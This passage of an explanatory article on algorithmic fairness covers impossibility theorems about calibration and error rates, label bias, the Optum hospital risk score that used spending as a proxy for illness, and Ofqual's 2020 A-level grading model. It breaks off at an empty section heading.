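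A district could keep calibrated scores and set a different cut-off for each group to equalise the shares flagged or the error rates. But it could then treat two students with the same score differently because of their group, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The same conflict in yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a version for decisions. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Equal PPV in every group is the counterpart of calibration for a yes-or-no flag, though a calibrated score can still produce unequal PPVs once someone applies a cut-off. The quantities are related by

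FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting correct and false flags. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the total number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

For example, a model might predict dropout in two groups of 3,000 students, with base rates of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, and have a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in both. In group A, 600 students will drop out and the model flags 420 of them. Those 420 must make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the model also flags 280 of the 2,400 who will stay, a false positive rate of about 12%. In group B, it flags 840 of the 1,200 who will drop out and 560 of the 1,800 who will stay, a false positive rate of about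 31%.

Chouldechova lists three ways to divide the unfairness. The district can hold any two of the quantities equal and let the third differ.

| | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| Group B, equal PPV and false negatives | 60% | 30% | 31% |
| Group B, equal PPV and false positives | 60% | 74% | 12% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 80% | 30% | 12% |

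If the district equalises false positive rates while holding PPV fixed, the model misses nearly three-quarters of the future dropouts in group B. The last row, which looks best for B, requires a model that separates dropouts from other students as well in B as in A. Without such a model, the district can equalise the error rates only by accepting more mistakes in A.

For COMPAS, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that equalising false positive rates while keeping PPV equal across the two groups would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. She suggests that letting PPV differ may sometimes be the best choice, and finds that even a small difference in PPV makes many more combinations of error rates possible.

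### How close a model can come

Few schools would insist that two groups' error rates match exactly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allows the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs to differ by a few points. It counts the combinations of whole-number percentages that satisfy the formula, across all pairs of base rates. There are 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of five points, there are still many combinations when base rates differ by up to 20 points.

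A count of combinations does not show that a real model can achieve any of them. In the dropout example, a five-point tolerance is not enough to meet all three criteria. If group B's PPV is allowed to be 65% and its false negative rate 35%, its false positive rate falls from 31% to 23%, which is still nearly 12 points above group A's. The tolerance is just enough for a better model with a PPV of 75% and a false negative rate of 30% in A, and 80% and 35% in B, because the false positive rates are then 5.8% and 10.8%.

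Flagging fewer people also narrows the gaps between groups, as Bell and colleagues found for programs with limited places. If groups A and B have PPVs of 60% and 65% and false negative rates of 70% and 75%, their false positive rates are 5% and 9%. No gap exceeds five points, but the model misses most dropouts, and a student in B who will stay is still almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in A.

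They then searched real data for sets of people that a program could flag while keeping all three quantities close across groups. In the results below, 30% of the people flagged had to be false positives.

| Data | Recorded base rates | Share of people a program could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese students, by sex | 21% and 23% | Any |
| Portuguese students, by parents' education | 17% to 26% | 5% to 55% |
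| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Ukrainian language exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |
| Diabetes patients in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |

Close agreement is therefore often possible when base rates differ by less than about 10 points, but it was not possible for the Ukrainian language exam, where the gap was six points. These results are also optimistic, because the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag. It showed that a fair selection is mathematically possible, but a developer has to find one using only what the school or clinic knows in advance.

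### The cost in accuracy

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) used four public programs to test whether correcting even one disparity makes a model less accurate. One was a plan by El Salvador's Ministry of Education to support the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador at greatest risk of dropping out. The others were mental health outreach in Kansas, housing inspections in California and an American website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

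They chose to equalise recall, the share of people in need whom the program reaches (one minus the false negative rate). They argue that for a program that hands out help, the most important error is missing someone in need. They set a separate cut-off for each group so that recall was equal and the total number of places stayed the same. To imitate real use, they chose the cut-offs using records from one year or quarter and tested them on records from a later one.

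Before the adjustment, the gaps in recall were large in every program. In El Salvador, the gap between students who were old for their grade and other students reached 250%. In Kansas, the models identified white people in need 40% to 100% more often than Black people in need. After the adjustment, the gaps were much smaller, and precision (also called PPV) changed by no more than one percentage point in any program.

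This is good evidence that a large disparity can be fixed with little loss of accuracy. When places are limited, changing the cut-offs swaps some people just above the line for others just below it, and the two sets may have similar risks. The El Salvador result is the least certain of the four because the researchers had only a few cohorts to test. The finding does not contradict the theorem, since Rodolfa and colleagues equalised one error rate and did not try to meet the other criteria. Their method also requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and using that information may be illegal. In 1991, Congress banned a similar method that ranked job applicants within ethnic groups.

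### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone, set where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

In a hypothetical clinic, every patient has either a 10% or a 50% risk of diabetes, and testing is worthwhile above 25%. A quarter of patients in group A and three-quarters in group B are at high risk, which gives base rates of 20% and 40%. The clinic tests everyone at 50% risk and nobody at 10%. It makes the same decision for patients with the same risk, yet the false positive rate is 16% in A and 63% in B because a larger share of group B is above the cut-off.

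To lower group B's false positive rate to 16%, the clinic could turn away three-quarters of the high-risk patients in B while still testing every high-risk patient in A. This rule is meant to protect group B, but the clinic would then miss 77% of the diabetes cases in that group, up from 6%, and leave them untreated. The clinic could instead raise group A's false positive rate by testing low-risk patients in A, but those patients would then have tests that are not worth having.

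Corbett-Davies and Goel used records from Broward County, Florida, to study what equalising false positive rates would require. They estimated that if 25% were the right cut-off for detaining defendants, the least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to use 17% for one race and 31% for the other, so defendants of both races would face the wrong cut-off. They also found that predictions were about as accurate for Black defendants as for white ones, despite the large gap in false positives. Error rates can therefore differ between groups even when there is no shortage of information about one of them.

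Calibration is not a sufficient test either. Suppose the clinic ignored the details that separate high-risk from low-risk patients in group A and gave everyone in A the group's average risk, 20%. The scores would still be calibrated, because 20% of those patients do have diabetes. But nobody in A would reach the 25% cut-off, not even the quarter of patients with a 50% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans by neighbourhood regardless of the applicant's own finances. A developer could accidentally do the same by leaving out a feature that matters for one group.

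In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) say their alternative works best where people broadly agree on the aim and nobody competes for places. Diabetes screening fits, because in principle a health service could test everyone who would benefit. In college admissions, by contrast, places are limited and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. Even there, they prove that for a broad family of such preferences, several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could have admitted. They conclude that a college should debate the trade-off openly and design its policy around the result. Petersen and Novick had reached a similar view in 1976.

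The argument is strong against enforcing equal error rates but weaker against measuring them. A large gap in error rates may arise because the groups have different risks, as in the clinic, or because the model works badly for one of them, and an investigator has to find out which. The argument also assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, which is often the point in dispute.

### Limits on a single criterion

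Recent work has looked for limits that apply even to someone who cares about only one kind of fairness. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) compares a model's average loss, a measure of how bad its mistakes are, in two groups. If some outcomes are unpredictable, the two losses can't be equal at any level below the best achievable for the group that is harder to predict. Suppose the best possible error rate is 20% for patients with a complicated disease and 5% for everyone else. The two rates can be equal only if the second group's rate rises to at least 20%. This is called levelling down, and the section on chest X-rays discusses it.

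Than also proves that a model too simple to represent one group's pattern will serve that group badly no matter how much data is available, as when a single slope had to fit two schools. Another theorem shows that when data is limited, the expected ratio between the groups' costs is at least one quarter in the worst case, even if a perfect rule exists. The practical meaning of this result is less clear, because a ratio of one would be perfect equality and the bound alone does not rule that out.

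Small groups raise a more practical problem, because chance can produce large gaps. If a school has 25 minority students who will not drop out, and the model's underlying false positive rate for such students is 20%, the school could easily measure anything from 4% to 36%, so a five-point tolerance means little for a group this small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends statistical tests that account for group size and identify groups too small to support any conclusion.

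### When the label is biased

All of these results assume that the recorded outcome is correct. If it is biased, a model can satisfy all three criteria and still treat one group much worse.

Suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B have an illness. Doctors have diagnosed every case in A but only half the cases in B, so the records show a base rate of 20% in both. A model that predicts the recorded diagnoses perfectly flags 20% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Measured against the records, its error rates are zero in both groups and its scores are calibrated. Yet it misses half of the sick people in group B and none in group A.

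The same bias distorts estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. If a better model flagged every sick person in group B, measured accuracy in that group would fall from 100% to 80%, because half of those flags would count as false positives against the records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* makes this argument about COMPAS, whose label was rearrest, not reoffending. Correcting for race may lower accuracy at predicting arrests without lowering accuracy at predicting crime. That depends on whether the correction matches the error in the label, which is hard to check because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so if they catch offenders from one group more often, her own comparison of error rates could be misleading.

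Thorndike had raised the problem in 1971, when he complained that earlier work assumed a perfectly unbiased measure of success. The problem may also affect Cleary's result, because she judged the SAT against college marks, and Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT could be biased but less so than the marks. Test makers later began checking whether students of equal ability from different groups were equally likely to answer each question correctly. They usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so the check can find one unfair question but would miss a fault that all the questions share.

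Calibration and error rates measure a model's predictions against recorded outcomes, and demographic parity does not use outcomes, so none of the three can show that the records are wrong. Detecting wrong records requires a second measure of the outcome, such as testing a random sample of patients from each group for the illness, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed it.

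## A hospital risk score that used spending as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score for nearly 50,000 patients of a large academic hospital. The researchers had the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results as well as their medical bills, so they could check spending against a second measure of illness. Investigators rarely have such a check on a biased label. The score predicted the bills about equally well for Black and white patients, but it underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

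### What the score was for

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programs for people with complicated illnesses. Patients get help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, which are meant to prevent emergencies. Because the programs are expensive, health systems use risk scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, they applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study was Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

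The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

Ideally, a program would choose the patients who would benefit most from it. That benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict need instead. Insurance claims record spending but contain no single figure for need. Optum's model used a year of claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, so spending was a proxy label for illness.

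Using spending as a measure of illness was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used risk scores, it judged them by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models. Sicker people cost more on average, and saving money is one aim of the programs.

### Sicker at the same score

The main sample included 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, for a total of 100,009 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient observed for one year). Everyone was insured, 71% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for older people.

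Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Because this count depends on what doctors write down, the researchers also used physical measurements. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol.

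To express the gap as a number of places, the researchers simulated swaps between patients. They replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The share of Black patients who get help is a different figure, easily confused with these percentages. The top 3% of the sample is about 3,000 patient-years, so the score placed roughly 4.5% of Black patient-years above the cut-off. The swaps would have raised this to about 12% and lowered the share for white patients from 2.8% to 1.8%.

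The 46.5% figure shows how large the gap was, but a better model would probably not reach it. The simulation used patients' recorded health in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance. It also only replaced white patients with Black patients, although some white patients below the cut-off were presumably sicker than some patients above it.

A demographic parity check would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of all patient-years but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so an auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the score favoured them.

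### Calibrated to cost but not to health

Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts, so the score was close to calibrated for spending within groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score was not calibrated for health.

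Both results are possible because spending was related to illness differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Any model that predicted these costs accurately would have rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

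The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only in comparisons of equally ill people. Overall, Black patients cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons why even insured patients may get less care than they need, including poor transport, jobs and child care that leave no time for appointments, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

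When a model uses spending to measure need, patients who get less care can appear to need less. Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill. In each group, ten people have five chronic conditions, ten have four, and nobody else has more than two. Full treatment costs $5,000 per condition per year. Group A gets full treatment, but group B lives far from the clinic and gets only 80% of it, so each condition in group B costs $4,000. Bills stay the same from year to year, so a model can predict next year's bill perfectly from this year's. The program enrols everyone with a predicted bill of at least $20,000.

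| Chronic conditions | Bill in group A | Bill in group B | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $25,000 | $20,000 | Both groups |
| Four | $20,000 | $16,000 | Group A only |

The program enrols 20 people from A and 10 from B. The model predicts cost without error in both groups. But if the program is meant for everyone with at least four conditions, the model's false negative rate is 0% in A and 50% in B. At a score of $20,000, patients in A have four conditions and patients in B have five, close to the 3.8 and 4.8 at the real hospital. This gap appears even if the model has no data on anyone's group, because last year's bill already reflects the missing care.

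The study therefore shows unequal errors, since the score misjudged illness in a way that harmed Black patients. It also shows that the score reproduced the pattern in spending, because predicted costs closely followed real costs in both groups. It does not show amplification in the strict sense. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) uses the case to illustrate how machine learning can "maintain and amplify inequity", but the measurements support only "maintain". Giving less extra care to people who already get too little might widen the gap in health over time, but the study did not measure this.

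This conflict also differs from the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which concerns several criteria applied to one outcome. Here, the score met a single criterion for spending but failed it for illness, so a developer could improve the score by predicting illness instead.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three new models on two-thirds of their data. The models all used the same method and left out race, and differed only in the label they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in the remaining third of the data.

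| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding patients with high values of all three outcomes, but the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who compared the models only on overall accuracy could easily have missed this. The avoidable cost label still measures money, but it counts the spending that tends to arise when routine care fails, and Black patients had almost twice as many emergency visits as white patients.

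After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the existing model but replaced its label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers concluded that label bias can be fixed without special statistical techniques for fairness.

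The 84% reduction is strong evidence that the label caused most of the measured gap, but weaker evidence of how much changing the label would help patients. The new label included a prediction of health, so it was likely to do well on a test that counted chronic conditions. The test also used past records rather than following patients whom a hospital had selected with the new score.

Every available health label also depends on who sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis. If doctors in the example miss one in five of group B's conditions, a model trained on recorded conditions gives a patient in B with five conditions the same rank as a patient in A with four. The spending label produced the same error. Blood tests are harder to distort, but records contain results only for patients who were tested.

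It is unclear how much missed diagnoses affected the real study. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), which gave doctors fewer chances to find early disease. If missed diagnoses from these fewer visits were the main effect, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded one. But Black patients also had more hospital stays and emergency visits, where doctors record diagnoses too. The blood pressure and blood sugar results make it unlikely that the gap came from record-keeping alone.

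Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who benefits from the program. Extra appointments may not help some very ill patients, and may help some patients with milder illness a lot. A health system could find out by offering places to eligible patients at random and comparing their results with those of the patients not chosen, though it would have to turn away some who might need the help.

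*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests AEquity, a tool for finding a bad label sooner, on the same three kinds of label. The study reports that 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, were enough to identify the least biased label, which could save a developer from building a full model for each option. But such a tool can only compare the labels that a developer supplies, and all of them may share the same fault.

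A developer can change a model's features as well as its label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of features affects which patients get a place in these programs. When the label is biased, more information can make a model worse at its real task. In the example with two groups, removing last year's bill is enough to correct the error. A model that uses only the number of conditions predicts an average of $4,500 per condition, whatever the patient's group. With the same 30 places, it would select all 20 people with five conditions and half of those with four, or about 15 people from each group. Its cost predictions would be less accurate by $2,000 or more for each of these patients, but it would be better at finding the sickest.

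### The manufacturer's defence and the doctors' decisions

Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It welcomed their confirmation that the model predicted cost well, but said in a statement reported by Healthcare Finance News that the score was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the most important of the other elements was the doctor's expertise. UnitedHealth also said that the model "was designed to" predict cost.

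The last point is true, but it does not justify using the model to decide who is ill enough for extra care. The point about doctors is a better defence, because many patients with high scores never joined the program and some with lower scores did. Only 1.3% of patient-years in the sample involved enrolment, although the hospital automatically identified 3%.

To test how much the doctors had corrected the score's bias, the researchers compared the patients who enrolled with those whom several simulated rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

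| Who gets the places | Black share |
|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% |
| Patients chosen at random at each score level, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health at each score level | 26.9% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues say the doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because chance could easily explain the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% (p = 0.83). If doctors had picked the sickest patients at each score level, the Black share would have been about 27%. The simulations left out things that affect real enrolment, such as some administrative rules, so the doctors were not responsible for all of the shortfall. Still, the results give little evidence that human review made the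 score's bias harmless.

### What changed after 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in *Science*. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The researchers had begun working unpaid with the manufacturer, in the hope of including better measures of health in a future version.

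Other companies used the study to distinguish their own products. Arcadia, which sells health data software, said its score combined predicted spending with predictions of avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. That score resembles the mixed label that reduced the gap in Optum's data, although spending is still one of its three parts. The actuarial firm Milliman tested its risk models for racial bias in 2020 with measures similar to the study's. Its models already left out past costs so that a patient's score would not rise when poor care led to overuse of services. In the example with two groups, leaving out past costs also helped patients who had received too little care.

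These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they don't show how many hospitals changed what they used. Finding high-risk patients who may need follow-up care after leaving hospital is the second most common use of AI in hospitals, according to an interview by the Missouri radio station KBIA (2025). In KFF's podcast interview *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), Obermeyer discussed bias in patient management and how much the industry had improved since the study.

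Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, argues that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist wants hospital leaders to audit a tool for equity before buying it and to require transparency in their contracts with vendors. For a risk score, such an audit would have to identify what the model was trained to predict and compare the health, not just the costs, of patients from different groups who have the same score.

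## The 2020 A-level grades in England

In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, built a model to predict the grade each student would have got in a cancelled exam. This was the outcome people cared about, whereas Optum's risk score predicted spending when hospitals wanted to know about illness. But Ofqual's model had almost no information about the individual student and relied mainly on how earlier students at the same school had done. Most social groups got about the same results as in earlier years, but the grades caused such an outcry that the government abandoned them within the month.

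### Replacing the exams

A-levels are subject exams that students in England usually take at 18, and universities use the results to choose applicants. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, and ministers asked for a grade distribution similar to that of other years.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) is the technical report on that year's grading. For every subject, each school or college sent the exam boards the grade its teachers estimated each student would have got in the exams, and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest.

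The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting the grades would have favoured students with optimistic teachers. Earlier research suggested that teachers are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. Ofqual therefore used the rankings, and ignored the grades except in small classes.

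### How the model set the grades

The exam boards ran the model separately for each subject at each school.

1. They took the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019 and calculated the share of students who had got each grade or higher.
2. They sorted students into ten bands by their average result at GCSE, the exams that students take at 16. National figures showed how students in each band usually went on to do in the subject. The boards used these figures to predict results for the school's past students and for its 2020 students.
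3. They adjusted the school's past results by the difference between the two predictions, so a school with a stronger group in 2020 got better grades.
4. They gave out the resulting grades in order of the teachers' ranking.

The formula for the first three steps, for grade k at school j, is

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

P is the share of 2020 students who should get grade k or higher, and c is the share of past students who did. The shares predicted from national figures are q for the 2020 students and p for the past students. The last term, r, is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records in 2020 or in the past data, whichever is lower, so the adjustment shrinks when many records are missing.

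In Ofqual's own example, 6.7% of a school's past students had got an A*. The national figures predicted 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for the 2020 group, and r was 0.89. The school's predicted share of A*s for 2020 was therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%, or 2.8 of its 35 students, so the three top-ranked students got an A*. The model also predicted that 3.1% would fail, so the student ranked 35th got a U, whatever grade the teachers had proposed.

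A final step moved the grade boundaries nationally to align each subject's overall results with a prediction. This changed the grades of students closest to a boundary first.

A student's place in the ranking was the only individual information the model used. Even GCSE results counted only towards the group's average. Unlike software that scores students' answers, the model did not use any of their work.

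### A strong student at a school with no past A*s

Suppose a school enters 20 students for a subject every year, and none of the 60 students from the past three years got an A*. Each year, one student is in the top GCSE band and the other 19 are in the sixth. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of students in the top band went on to get an A*, compared with 0.2% in the sixth band. The national figures therefore predict about 2.0% A*s for both the past students and the 2020 group. If everyone has GCSE records, the school's share of A*s is

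0 + 1 × (2.0 − 2.0) = 0%

The student at the top of the ranking cannot get an A* from this calculation, however good they are. If three of the 60 past students got an A, the model gives this student an A and places them midway between the A and A* boundaries. The student could then get an A* only if the national step lowered the A* boundary by half a grade.

The school's record may also be bad luck. Even if each of its past students had the usual national chance of an A*, there would be about a 23% probability that the school would go three years without one.

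A school with no past A*s could get one if its 2020 students had better GCSE results than their predecessors. With two students in the top band instead of one, the predicted share of A*s is 1.8%, or 0.4 of a student, which rounds down to zero. With three, it is 3.6%, or 0.7 of a student, which rounds up to one, so the top-ranked student gets an A*. That student's grade therefore depends on how well their classmates did in their GCSEs.

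### Why small classes did better

A few past students are a poor guide to future results, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. The rule used the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 (n₁) and the number in the past data (n₂):

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

The boards used the teachers' grades if H was below 5, the model's grades if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. For a school that entered the same number of students every year, H was 1.5 times that number, so a class of three or fewer kept its teachers' grades and a class of ten or more got the model's. For a class of six, the teachers' grades had a weight of 60%.

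Because the teachers' grades were generous, top grades rose most in the subjects with the smallest classes.

| Subject | Schools where teachers' grades stood | Schools where only the model counted | Change in grades at A or above since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 68.9% | 3.2% | +16.5 points |
| German | 69.7% | 2.1% | +13.3 |
| Further maths | 38.4% | 17.8% | +8.7 |
| Maths | 9.1% | 70.9% | +0.8 |
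| Psychology | 8.3% | 71.2% | +0.5 |
| Sociology | 10.6% | 64.8% | +0.2 |

The effect is especially clear among students who took both maths and further maths. In 2019, 73.3% of them got a higher grade in maths than in further maths, compared with 57.4% in 2020.

Ofqual had expected this inflation and considered cancelling it out by lowering everyone's grades. It decided against this because students in large classes would have got worse grades to make up for generous grades in small ones. However, they still had to compete for university places with students whose grades were inflated.

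Fee-charging independent schools gained from the exception because they tend to have smaller classes, as head teachers' union leader Geoff Barton explained in *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (Tes).

### Which grades fell and which schools gained

The process lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, 35.6% by one grade and 3.5% by two or more. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong, because the teachers' grades were too high overall. Even after these changes, the national share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019.

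The increase varied by type of school.

| Type of school | A or above in 2019 | A or above in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 points |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, outside council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

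In relative terms, top grades grew by 11% at independent schools, 10% at comprehensives and only 1.5% at colleges. The 4.7-point rise at independent schools looks unusual because they started from a much higher level.

The gap between independent schools and colleges widened from 23.4 to 27.8 points. This is amplification in the strict sense, but much of it probably came from the small-class exception, which left teachers' generous grades in place. Some of the change may also be normal variation, because independent schools' share of top grades had fallen by 1.9 points the year before.

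### How accurate was the model?

Ofqual tested the model by predicting the 2019 grades from earlier results and checking the predictions against the actual grades. It compared 11 approaches, including several kinds of regression, and none clearly beat the one it chose. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model's predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students, counting only schools with at least ten students in the subject.

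Being within one grade is a lenient standard, because giving every student in the country a B would have met it for 68% of the 2019 results. One grade can also decide whether a student gets a university place.

The test also used more accurate rankings than any teacher could have given in advance. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. The results therefore show how well the model could do with perfect rankings, and its accuracy in 2020 was probably lower.

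In A-level biology, the model was less accurate for schools with weaker past results. Ofqual said this did not disadvantage them because the errors were not biased in either direction. But a student at one of these schools was still more likely to get the wrong grade, even if that grade was as likely to be too high as too low.

### Stable groups and unfair individual grades

In its equality analysis, Ofqual compared the results of about 470,000 A-level entries in 2020 with those of 2018 and 2019. It divided students into three groups by how deprived their neighbourhoods were. The 2020 process reproduced the existing gap between the best-off and worst-off groups in grades at A or above, which was 7.8 percentage points in 2018, 7.6 in 2019 and 7.3 in 2020. Among students with high GCSE results, the share of these grades rose by 3.8 points in the worst-off group and 3.7 in the best-off.

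The clearest change was in the gap between boys and girls. Boys had done better than girls with similar backgrounds and GCSE results by 0.16 of a grade in 2018 and 0.11 in 2019, but this lead disappeared in 2020. Ofqual described this as the continuation of an earlier trend, although the change was more than twice as large as the change from 2018 to 2019.

Carr (2020) reported that poorer students were more likely to have had their teachers' grades lowered. Ofqual replied that it had found no evidence of bias. According to Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020), Ofqual later clarified that poorer students lost more of the grades from B to E but fewer of the As and A*s.

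The two sides made different comparisons. Suppose 80% of better-off students and 73% of poorer students normally get a C or above, and teachers predict 88% and 84%. A model that restores the normal figures lowers the better-off group's rate by 8 points and the poorer group's by 11. Poorer students lose more compared with their teachers' grades, but the gap between the groups is the same 7 points as in earlier years. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the teachers were right to expect the gap to narrow, and without exams nobody could check this directly.

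Other critics objected to any use of a school's history. One warned before the results came out that students would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". The warning appears in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a collection of emails released under freedom of information law.

Stable group averages do not answer this objection, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two schools in poor areas each have 20 students. One has never had an A*, while the other gets one every year. In 2020 the only student who would have earned an A* is at the first school. The model gives that student an A and gives an A* to the best student at the second school. The 40 students get the right number of A*s overall, so an equality analysis does not detect that two of them have the wrong grade.

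Schools' results vary from year to year, and the model partly smoothed out this variation. When Ofqual tested it on GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. Ofqual took the smaller predicted changes as a sign that the model would not widen gaps between groups. But the smoothing also meant that students at a rapidly improving school could expect grades that were too low.

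The model could hardly have avoided this. Each school ranked its students only against their own classmates, so the rankings could not show whether the best student at one school was better than the best at another. Ofqual could have given more weight to teachers' grades, but that would have brought back the differences in how generously schools graded. Economics Observatory notes that avoiding grade inflation was a key aim of the approach, so Ofqual had even less room to rely on teachers' grades.

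### The return to teachers' grades

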